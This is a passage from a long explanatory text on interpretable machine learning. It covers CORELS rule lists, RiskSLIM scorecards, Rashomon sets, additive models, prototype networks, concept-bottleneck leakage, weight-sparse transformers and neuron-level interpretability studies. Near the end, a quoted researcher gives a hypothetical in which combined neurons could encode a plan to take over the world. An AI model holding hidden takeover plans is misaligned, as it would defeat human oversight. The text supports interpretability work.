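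Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version of this rule would only require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### Error plus a penalty for size

To find a model that is both accurate and short, a program needs one number that covers both:

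objective = share of training cases the model gets wrong + λ × size

For a rule list, size is the number of rules, not counting the final "otherwise". With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Here are four invented lists for the bank.

| List | Rules | Error | Objective, λ = 0.01 | Objective, λ = 0.005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
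| A | 2 | 0.230 | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| B | 3 | 0.200 | 0.230 | 0.215 |
| C | 4 | 0.195 | 0.235 | 0.215 |
| D | 9 | 0.150 | 0.240 | 0.195 |

At λ = 0.01 the program returns B, because C's fourth rule removes only half a point of error and D needs six more rules than B to remove five points. At λ = 0.005 it returns D. The bank must choose λ, which determines how much training accuracy it gives up for a shorter list.

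Most learners add one condition at a time and never revise the earlier ones. Rudin says they may end up with 200 conditions where five would do equally well. If such a learner returns a poor model, the bank can't tell whether rule lists are unsuitable for its data or the learner missed a good rule list. A program that proves it has found the rule list with the lowest objective value removes that doubt, at least for the training data and the conditions it was given.

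### How CORELS searches

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a group that includes Rudin, present such a program, CORELS. In their main experiment it could choose from about 122 ready-made conditions. These make 1.8 million ordered lists of three rules and about 5 × 10²⁰ lists of ten, so checking every list is out of the question. CORELS builds lists from the top and discards most of them unseen:

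1. Keep a record of the best complete list so far.
2. Take the beginning of a list and add one more rule.
3. Work out a lower bound: the share of all records that the rules so far get wrong, plus λ times the number of rules.
4. If no list with this beginning can beat the best one, discard them all.
5. Stop when there are no beginnings left to extend.

Step 4 is safe because the first rule that fires decides a case, so later rules can't correct an earlier rule's mistakes. Suppose the best list so far is B, with an objective of 0.230, and two new rules already misclassify 20.5% of borrowers. Their bound is 0.205 + 0.02 = 0.225, which is below 0.230. But a third rule would raise it to at least 0.235, so CORELS skips every longer list that starts with these two.

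Other theorems shrink the search further. Each rule in the best list must decide at least a share λ of the records, since otherwise deleting it would reduce the penalty for length by more than it could add in errors. And if two beginnings contain the same conditions in a different order, they leave the same records undecided, so CORELS only has to keep the one with fewer errors. Angelino and colleagues could not solve most problems of reasonable size without this last shortcut. With it, CORELS usually finds the best list in seconds and proves within about ten minutes that it is the best.

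### Four lines against COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS on ProPublica's records of 6,907 defendants in Broward County, to predict who would face a new charge within two years. They split the data ten ways into training and test sets and used λ = 0.005. In seven of the ten rounds CORELS returned this list or one much like it:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
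2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The other three rounds added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three priors. (Rudin's article prints a version in which the second rule covers ages 21 to 23.)

| | CORELS | COMPAS |
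| --- | --- | --- |
| Average test accuracy | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Standard deviation over ten test sets | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |
| Information needed | age, sex, prior offences | more than 130 answers |
| Calculation | public | secret |

Neither COMPAS nor CORELS is very accurate. About 54% of the defendants faced no new charge, so predicting "no" for everyone would be right about 54% of the time. The comparison also reduces COMPAS's ten risk levels to a yes or no, which hides any advantage it has in ranking people within those two groups. ProPublica's data also need correcting. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that COMPAS's accuracy for Black defendants stayed similar after a correction, but the CORELS figures come from the uncorrected data.

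Random forests, support vector machines and boosting did no better than CORELS on these records. Neither did CART, which builds a tree by choosing one test at a time. So the experiment is good evidence that a black box wasn't needed here, but it doesn't show that a provably optimal search makes a model more accurate.

The list also repeats the pattern that ProPublica objected to in COMPAS. It wrongly flags Black defendants more often than white ones, although race isn't among its conditions. When Angelino and colleagues made race available, none of the optimal lists used it. But the list does use age and criminal history, and Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had more past crimes (4.4 against 2.6). A readable list can still be unfair, but anyone who objects to it can see which rule is responsible.

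CORELS had a clearer advantage over a simplified model in a study of New York police stops. Officers had frisked or searched 325,800 people suspected of carrying a weapon and found one on 3.3% of them. The simplified model was a three-item score that Goel and colleagues had derived from a regression with 7,705 variables. Every CORELS model found at least 40% of the weapons while flagging fewer than 25% of the stops. The three-item score had to flag over 30% of the stops to find as many weapons as the best CORELS model, and at stricter thresholds it found fewer than 25% of them.

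### Scores with small whole numbers

Doctors, courts and lenders often prefer a scorecard, a linear model in which each condition adds or subtracts a few points. Experts have traditionally picked the points by hand or rounded the weights of a logistic regression. Rounding can remove conditions that matter. If a regression gives each of three warning signs a weight of 0.4, all three round to 0, although together they more than triple the odds of default. Multiplying the weights before rounding helps, but it produces larger numbers and can distort the risk estimates.

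Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, search for the best whole numbers directly. Their method, RiskSLIM, minimizes

average of log(1 + exp(−y × score)) + λ × number of non-zero points

Here y is 1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't. The first term is the usual loss for logistic regression, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. In the version Rudin describes, all points must be whole numbers from −10 to 10.

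The loss is bowl-shaped, so a flat plane that touches it at one point lies below it everywhere else. RiskSLIM replaces the loss with a few such planes, finds the best whole-number points under this easier approximation, and adds a new plane where the approximation is too low. The planes give a lower bound on the loss of any scorecard, so once the best scorecard found so far reaches that bound, it is provably optimal. RiskSLIM adds its planes during a single search, whereas earlier methods of this kind solved the whole-number problem from scratch after each new plane, which took exponentially longer every time.

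One of its scorecards predicts arrest within three years of release from prison. It gives a point for each of four conditions, including at least two prior arrests and release between the ages of 18 and 24, and takes one off for release at 40 or later. The risk follows from the total:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(1 − total))

A total of 1 means a risk of 50%, 2 means 73.1%, and −1 means 11.9%.

The proof of optimality is useful even when the best possible scorecard performs poorly. If a hospital allows no more than five items, the proof rules out a bad search by its analysts, so the hospital knows that its limit is too strict. Ustun and Rudin built a scorecard with Massachusetts General Hospital to predict seizures in intensive care.

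### Optimal trees in 2025 and 2026

For trees, size in the objective usually means the number of leaves. The statistician Leo Breiman, who helped create CART, gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. Rudin replies that the B applies to CART, which doesn't search for the best tree, and that programs can now find accurate, sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. Optimization doesn't guarantee an improvement, though, and Rudin notes that the optimal trees sold by the company Interpretable AI did no better than CART in many of the comparisons reported in 2017.

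Newer programs can list all the good trees instead of returning only one. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes a program that people can stop at any time and still use the trees found so far. It saves time at the bottom of the tree by counting how often features occur together among positive and negative cases, then calculating the errors of every two-level tree from these counts.

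The search for the best tree works with yes-or-no features and a fixed maximum depth. An income column with 1,000 different values allows 999 thresholds, and each becomes a separate feature unless someone chooses a few in advance. This problem is NP-complete, so faster computers won't remove the difficulty. Researchers were still working on scaling the search in late 2026, in *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026) and *Recursive Pricing and Incumbent Subtree Column Generation for Solving Optimal Classification Trees* (2026). Others accept nearly optimal trees to gain speed, as in SPLIT, a 2025 method cited in *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026).

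### Why a simple model might be among the good ones

Even a perfect search finds nothing if no simple model is accurate. Rudin expects that one often exists, because many datasets allow a large number of different models that are about equally good. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind that comes close to the best:

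objective(f) ≤ (1 + ε) × lowest objective

If B is the best list at λ = 0.01 and ε is 0.05, the limit is 1.05 × 0.230 = 0.2415, so the set contains lists B, C and D but not A. Such sets can be large. McTavish and colleagues collected thousands of near-best trees for COMPAS. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to calculate the whole set for rule lists.

Rudin argues that if many varied models are good, at least one of them is probably interpretable. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) proves a version of this under two conditions. If every function within some distance δ of a good complex model is also good, and every complex function has a simpler one within δ, then a good simpler function must exist. If the Rashomon set (the set of good models) has room for four non-overlapping neighbourhoods of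 radius δ, there are at least four good simpler functions.

Noise could explain why the set is so often large. Borrowers with identical records don't all repay, so even the best model makes many mistakes. If the bank tests a model on 1,000 borrowers and the true error rate is 5%, chance alone moves the measured rate by about 0.7 percentage points. If the true rate is 30%, chance moves the measured rate by about 1.4 points, which makes good models harder to tell apart. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), by Semenova and colleagues, argues that noise makes the loss vary more, so complex models do worse on new data. The analyst responds by switching to a simpler class of models, in which a larger share of the models are close to the best. For ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights, the paper proves directly that adding noise to the features increases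 this share.

The argument holds only if outcomes are noisy and simple models can approximate complex ones. It fails when a complicated function determines every label without noise, a case that *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) mentions. The argument from noise also depends on the analyst choosing a simpler class of models.

A harder problem is that "simpler" in the theorem doesn't mean readable. A polynomial of degree three is simpler than one of degree ten, but with 40 features it can have 12,341 terms. No theorem here implies that the bank's Rashomon set contains a list of four rules. The bank has to run an algorithm like CORELS to find out whether it does.

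A large Rashomon set also has a drawback for applicants, because two equally good models may disagree about the same person. Whether she gets the loan can then depend on which model the bank happened to choose. Rudin sees the variety as an advantage because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them. That is a fair reason for the bank to value the variety, but it is less reassuring to a rejected applicant whom the other model would have accepted.

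### What the evidence says about accuracy

Some of the earliest support for Rudin's view came from credit scoring. Bruce Hoadley, who designed scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), wrote in response to Breiman's 2001 paper that a large scorecard had slightly beaten a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman thought this was an exception. In 2018 FICO held a competition in which entrants had to train a black box to predict credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did as well as the black boxes, and an additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, won the FICO Recognition Prize. But Rudin was on the winning team and gives no scores for the other entries.

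Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, claim that almost all methods perform similarly in many domains. Selbæk and Hammer (September 2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines with simpler models on tabular datasets and found a modest gap in performance. For classification they measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

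They also built a predictor out of SHAP explanations. For each feature, they averaged the SHAP values of training cases with similar values of that feature, which gives a curve. To predict a new case, they read one value off each curve and added the values up.

| Predictor | AUC | Pairs ranked wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black boxes, average of four kinds | 0.917 | 8.3% |
| Additive model fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 | 10.0% |
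| Predictor rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 | 10.5% |
| Linear model | 0.883 | 11.7% |

Selbæk and Hammer conclude that the results count somewhat against Rudin's argument. The black box is the most accurate model, and its explanations are nearly as informative about the outcomes as the additive model is.

The first half of that claim holds for these datasets. Replacing the black boxes with the additive model would increase ranking errors by about a fifth. The true increase from using a readable model may be larger, because the additive model was not limited to a few features, and one of the datasets has 57. It may also be smaller, because the study didn't include optimal trees or rounds of cleaning the data. Selbæk and Hammer left out datasets made up mostly of yes-or-no columns, including a well-known German credit dataset, so the result may not apply to a lender's records.

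The second half is weaker. The predictor rebuilt from SHAP is itself an additive model, so it can't show how features interact. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black box's remaining advantage to these interactions, so the explanations leave out the bank's reason for choosing it. Someone who wants additive curves could use the fitted additive model instead, which is slightly more accurate than the rebuilt predictor and calculates its predictions directly from its curves. Selbæk and Hammer themselves say that both choices lose the same information, although the black box can still use it to predict.

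The gap also shows that Rudin's proposed rule is vague, because it is unclear whether an AUC of 0.900 counts as the same level of performance as 0.917. A regulator would have to set a margin, and with small test sets, chance could determine whether a model falls within it. The weaker proposal avoids the need for a margin because the bank would publish both figures.

### Cost, images and medicine

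Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take more work, because someone has to decide what "interpretable" means for the task, construct meaningful features and solve a hard optimization problem. Many organizations have no one trained to do this. Rudin answers that when the stakes are high, analysts' time costs less than a flawed model. That may be true for society as a whole, but a vendor that sells secret scores isn't harmed by a wrongly refused loan or an overlong prison sentence, and publishing a four-line model would leave it with little to sell. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for a public model.

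Vendors also argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should improve only when the person becomes more creditworthy. This reply works for late payments, which applicants can reduce only by paying on time. It is weaker for features that only correlate with repayment, since people could change those without becoming more likely to repay.

Images and text are the clearest exception to the claim about accuracy. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so there is little noise to create a large Rashomon set. Rudin agrees that complex neural networks dominate both fields. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of an image with stored examples. So far, it has been about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was derived from.

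In *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, Bektaş and Gönen (2025) agree with Rudin but admit that simple scores and rules may lack accuracy on complex medical datasets such as gene measurements. They recommend more flexible models, including one that compares patients separately on each group of related genes and learns how much weight to give each group. In a study of tumour volume, a model of this kind was at least as accurate as random forests and used far fewer features. A doctor can see from the weights which groups matter, but not how the model reached a particular patient's prediction, so it is much less readable than a scorecard.

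Post-hoc explanation in medicine is easiest to defend when no interpretable model is as accurate as the black box, because a less accurate model would miss more diagnoses. Rudin's rule would allow the black box in that situation, but people disagree about how often it arises. Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box, though her experience came mostly from tabular data on patients, defendants and borrowers, not from medical scans.

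### What EU law requires

European Union law requires explanations of some automated decisions, but it doesn't forbid black boxes, even when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it ruled that the person must receive an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula alone is not enough. Article 86 of the AI Act, which under the Act as adopted applies from 2 August 2026, adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that certain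 high-risk systems, including credit scoring, played in a decision, where other EU law doesn't already provide one. A lender that explains its network with an untested surrogate is therefore taking a legal risk, because the surrogate's rules may not be the principles the network actually applied.

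## Interpretable models beyond rules, trees and linear models

A bank that wants an inherently interpretable model can also choose from several newer designs. Some of them work on images and text, where short rules over raw inputs are meaningless. Each design is a possible counterexample to the claim that only rules, decision trees and linear models are interpretable. Whether it is one depends on whether the version people read is a set of rules, a tree or a list of weights. It can't depend on whether a translation into rules exists, because any classifier with finitely many possible inputs can be rewritten as a rule set with one rule per input.

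### Additive models

A generalized additive model adds up one curve per feature. For the bank it would look like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here p is the risk of default and β₀ is a constant. In a linear model each f is a straight line, but in an additive model it can bend or jump. The two curves below are invented and written as steps.

| Debt repayments, share of income | Points | Late payments | Points |
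| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| under 20% | −0.8 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 20% to 39% | −0.2 | 1 | +0.3 |
| 40% to 49% | +1.1 | 2 or more | +1.0 |
| 50% or more | +1.9 | | |

With β₀ = −1, applicant 4 (55% and no late payments) gets −1 + 1.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which corresponds to a risk of 62%. The loan officer can see how much the applicant's debts raised the risk. The model itself calculates the risk from these numbers, which is not true of SHAP values.

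An explainable boosting machine is an additive model that learns its curves from many small trees. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how the algorithm cycles through the features many times, fitting a shallow tree on one feature at a time to correct the current errors. Because each tree tests only one feature, all the trees for that feature add up to a single curve, so people can read this ensemble, although most tree ensembles are black boxes. The algorithm also looks for pairs of features that interact and adds a term for each, displayed as a coloured grid.

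They quote these AUC figures from the documentation of InterpretML, the software package that provides the method.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost (boosted trees) | Explainable boosting machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 0.907 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Card fraud | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The additive model matches or beats the boosted trees on all three datasets, but it is clearly better than logistic regression only on the income dataset. The three datasets are a small sample chosen by the method's developers, and Selbæk and Hammer found in their comparison that black boxes performed modestly better.

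The best-known additive model predicts deaths from pneumonia. Caruana, Lou and colleagues built it for *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) from the records of about 14,000 patients. One of its terms lowers the predicted risk for people with asthma, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Asthmatics in the data did die less often than other patients, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat at home would have sent away some of the patients who most needed hospital care.

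A team in the 1990s had already found the same pattern in a set of learned rules. Their neural network predicted better than their other models, but they decided against using it on patients because it had probably learned the asthma pattern too, and might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. With the readable 2015 model, doctors can set the asthma term to zero and keep the rest. Deleting the asthma column before training would be less safe, because other features common among asthmatics could take over its effect. The 2015 model also predicted well, with an AUC of about 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a random forest and 0.84 for logistic regression.

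Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so its term is a single weight, and a logistic regression could also have exposed the problem. The case is good evidence for models whose terms people can inspect and edit, but it doesn't show much about the value of curves. Curves matter for features like age, where the risk stays low for decades and then climbs.

The main objection to additive models is that several of them can fit the same data equally well but explain it differently. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2021), Chang, Tan and colleagues found that different training algorithms could produce contradictory curves with similar accuracy. Liyanage and Thayasivam's income model is another example. When they retuned it to treat men and women more equally, sex fell from the fourth most important feature to the tenth, while the AUC barely changed (0.929 to 0.928). They interpret this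 as reduced reliance on sex, which may be partly right, but the dataset also records whether someone is a husband or a wife, so some of the effect could have moved to that column.

Pair terms add another ambiguity, because the same model can be written with different curves. For example, the "and" rule gives a score of x₁ × x₂, where each feature is 0 or 1. One version has no curves for the single features and puts everything in the pair term. Another gives each feature a curve worth 0.5 when it is 1, and subtracts 0.5 in the pair term when only one of them is 1. Both versions make the same predictions, but a reader who looks only at the single-feature curves will conclude from the first that debts alone have no effect, and from the second that they raise the risk. Software can avoid this by fixing a convention, such as moving as much as possible out of the pair terms.

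Each model's full set of terms is an exact account of that model. The curves show an applicant why a bank's model led it to refuse her, even if another bank's equally accurate model has different curves. But a doctor who wants to learn what makes pneumonia dangerous needs more than one model, and should trust only the patterns that appear in most of them.

Additive models are close relatives of linear models. The invented example is a linear model with seven yes-or-no features, one for each step, and so is any explainable boosting machine without pair terms. The curves don't have to be made of steps. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, use a small neural network for each feature and each pair, with constraints that keep the curves smooth and, where an insurer requires it, always rising or always falling. Their definition of an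 interpretable model doesn't require anyone to know what every parameter means, which is reasonable here because someone can plot a one-input network in full and ignore its weights. Additive models therefore refute the claim if "linear" means straight lines, but someone could defend it by stretching "linear" to cover any sum of separate effects.

### Prototype networks

Prototype networks bring the idea of explaining by similar cases to images. Chen, Li and colleagues, a group that includes Rudin, introduced the best-known design in *This Looks Like That* (2019). It classifies an image in these steps:

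1. Convolutional layers turn the image into a grid of vectors, each describing one patch.
2. The network measures the squared distance d² from each patch to a set of stored prototypes, which are patches from training images.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant, and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype.
4. The score for a class is a weighted sum of these similarities.

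Suppose the bank uses such a network to sort scanned letters, and two of its prototypes for "court notice" are a round stamp and a printed case number. If the patch closest to the stamp has d² = 0.1, and ε is 0.0001, the similarity is log(1.1 / 0.1001) = 2.4. If no patch resembles the case number and the smallest d² is 4, the similarity is log(5 / 4.0001) = 0.2. With weights of 1.2 and 0.9, the class score is 1.2 × 2.4 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 3.1, nearly all of it from the stamp. A clerk sees the patch from the new letter next to the stored stamp, along with the stamp's share of the score.

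Chen and colleagues tested the design on photographs of 200 bird species. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks built on the same convolutional layers.

The network measures similarity by comparing vectors, and a person may disagree with the result. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that barely visible changes to a photograph could make the network match a patch to something that looked entirely different. Ordinary image compression also changed the similarities. Even when two patches do look alike, the clerk can't tell whether the network matched the colour, the shape or the texture. The highlighted patch may also be misleading, because in a deep network each vector in the grid can depend on parts of the image outside its patch.

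In 2021, Nauta and colleagues proposed a partial remedy that changes the colour, shape, texture or contrast of the training image and measures how much the similarity to the prototype falls. The clerk could then see that the network matched the stamp mainly by its colour, and notice that a red logo might fool it. This method tests the similarity from outside, as one would test any black box, so the explanation no longer comes entirely from the network itself.

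The deep version of a prototype model ends in a linear model. Unlike in an ordinary linear model, the features have no names or units, and readers learn what each one means from an example. They can understand the model only to the extent that the network's measure of similarity matches their own. Bien and Tibshirani's prototypes for tables involve no weighted sum, so they remain a separate kind of interpretable model.

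### Concept bottlenecks and what leaks through them

A concept bottleneck model gives its learned features names. It has two parts:

ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ)

The network g turns an input such as an x-ray into scores ĉ for concepts that people chose in advance, such as "bone spurs" or "narrow joint space". The predictor f, usually a linear model, computes the class ŷ from these scores alone. A doctor sees the concepts and their weights. If the model has missed a bone spur, the doctor can correct that score, and f recalculates the prediction.

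In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) compared three ways of training such a model. On the bird photographs, training f on the true concepts, separately from g, gave an error rate of 24.0%. Training both together gave 19.9%, and an ordinary network without a bottleneck gave 17.5%. For grading arthritis in knee x-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary network, and correcting two concepts per patient reduced the typical error by about a quarter.

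Joint training may lower error because the decimals of a concept score, which is a number between 0 and 1, can carry information unrelated to the concept. Suppose the bank's model has a concept "irregular income", and two applicants both have regular incomes. The network scores one 0.10 and the other 0.20 because they live in different postcodes. A reader would take both scores as "no". But if f predicts default when 10 × score is above 1.5, the model refuses the second applicant because of her postcode, although the printed reason is about her income.

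Researchers call this leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it by training a network on two concepts, whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, and then showing it only other digits. The answer to both questions was always no, so the concepts should have been useless, yet the network's scores for them still predicted better than chance whether the digit was odd or even.

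*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures of leakage. The first compares how much information the predicted scores carry about the class with how much the true concepts carry. In the postcode example, suppose that half of the applicants default, all have regular incomes, and those in one postcode always default. The true concept gives 0 bits of information about who defaults, while the score reveals it completely and so gives 1 bit, which means that 1 bit has leaked. The second measure compares how much information the scores carry about each other with how much the true concepts carry about each other. Parisini and colleagues found that both measures help predict how a model behaves when someone corrects its concepts. This is a useful test because a doctor's correction can make the prediction worse if f relied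 on the decimals that the correction erases.

Another 2025 paper, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argues that ordinary training only requires a score to predict its concept, so the score can also carry other information. It adds a penalty for this extra information. A cruder remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to f. Both postcodes would then give 0 and the same prediction. Rounding usually lowers accuracy somewhat, and if g learns to encode other information in the rounded scores, a model with 100 concepts can still pass up to 100 bits to f. Rounding also doesn't show which parts of the input g used to classify an income as irregular.

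Concept bottlenecks don't refute the claim that only rules, decision trees and linear models are interpretable, because the part a person reads is a linear model, or sometimes a small tree. Its inputs come from a network that nobody can read. Concept bottlenecks do let people use linear models and trees on photographs and text, provided that someone has labelled the concepts and checked for leakage.

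### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In prototype networks and concept bottleneck models, people read only the last step and trust the features the network computes before it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make a language model's internal computations readable too. They set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero, so a person would need to follow only a few connections for each neuron.

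Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit, a set of units and connections, that could still do the task with every other unit frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Switching off only the circuit made performance on the task collapse.

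One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 units and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron switches on at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. A positive value produces a double mark and a negative value a single one.

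Someone could summarize this as the rule "if the string opened with a single quotation mark, close it with a single quotation mark." But a rule like this would leave out something important in another task, where the model has to close a simple list with one bracket and a list inside a list with two. Its circuit marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and predicts two brackets if the average is high enough.

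Suppose a simple list of ten symbols has one opening bracket, for an average of 0.1, and a nested list of ten symbols has two, for an average of 0.2. A threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list grows to 40 symbols and still has two opening brackets, the average falls to 2/40 = 0.05, and the model treats it as a simple list. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. They also fooled the model by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. The weakness with long lists also appeared in ordinary models of similar ability.

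That prediction is the best evidence in this section for a new kind of interpretable model. The circuit describes how the model works and where it goes wrong, while the rule "two brackets for nested lists" describes only what the model should do. A reader can follow the circuit as a short procedure that detects, averages, compares and copies. Rewriting this procedure as rules would require a separate case for each length of text.

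This evidence comes from small circuits in small models. Gao and colleagues interpreted the circuits for three tasks by hand, choosing tasks whose circuits looked simple, and each task took a researcher about a day. The main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections, of which the circuit uses 9. But the parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and units left out of the simplified account add 1,217 more. Someone who didn't already know the task would struggle to find that circuit. The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a frontier model this way.

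They respond by using a sparse model as a readable counterpart to an ordinary one. They take a trained ordinary model and train a sparse model to match it, along with "bridges" that translate the values in each layer of one model into values for the other. In a first test, they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridge. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar change on a second task worked less well. Used this way, the sparse model is still a surrogate, but one that people can check at every layer.

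*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. It reports that people can interpret a substantial share of the non-zero weights one by one, a far larger share than in an ordinary model. It correctly adds that the zeros are trivially interpretable, but in a model where 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, counting them would give a score of 99.9% even if nobody could interpret any of the others.

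### Neurons in ordinary language models

Sparse models would be unnecessary if ordinary models were already readable. For years most researchers believed ordinary models weren't, because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous example in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts, and studied the separated concepts instead of the neurons.

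In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped discover some of the original examples. On a second look, the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Neurons often begin to detect related things as they learn. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

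Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and says the figure depends on thresholds and on what counts as one thing. With enough imagination, a person can find a common theme in almost any set of examples. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. For a fairer comparison using the same model, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the model used for the 1.7% figure.

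A convincing description could still be wrong, so a better test is whether it predicts anything. Cammarata's colleagues ran such tests in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They had AI agents write a short description of each neuron in a related model. Using only the description, another AI model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text seldom comes close to activating a specialized neuron. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. They also concede that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

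In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study published in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined what a neuron adds to the model's output when it is active. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is stronger evidence than a list of activating texts because it concerns the neuron's effect on the output.

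Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons can also be as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, which had replaced neurons in this kind of analysis. If so, researchers can often study the model's neurons directly, without the autoencoder, a second network whose features might not match the model's computation.

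### From readable neurons to a readable model

Readable neurons would make large language models much more decomposable in Lipton's sense, though a person would still have to put the neurons together. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep its prediction loss from rising more than 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues had measured that same rise when they kept only the strongest 7.8% of certain neurons.

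| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed | Neurons needed per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest (270 million parameters) | 37.9% | about 14,000 |
| Largest (27 billion parameters) | 21.5% | about 286,000 |

Larger models use a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. That total increased less in the other three families of ordinary models, by between 1.4 and 6.1 times, over narrower ranges of size. At one second per neuron description, reading how the largest Gemma 3 model arrived at a single token would take 79 hours. If 3% of those neurons could not be explained, as in Cammarata's audit of a different model, that would be more than 8,000 neurons. The linear model with 10,000 features was also too large to read, even though each of its weights had a clear meaning.

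Meaning can also lie in combinations of neurons. In the Hindustan Times article, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. 286,000 active neurons form about 41 billion pairs, too many for anyone to check by reading.

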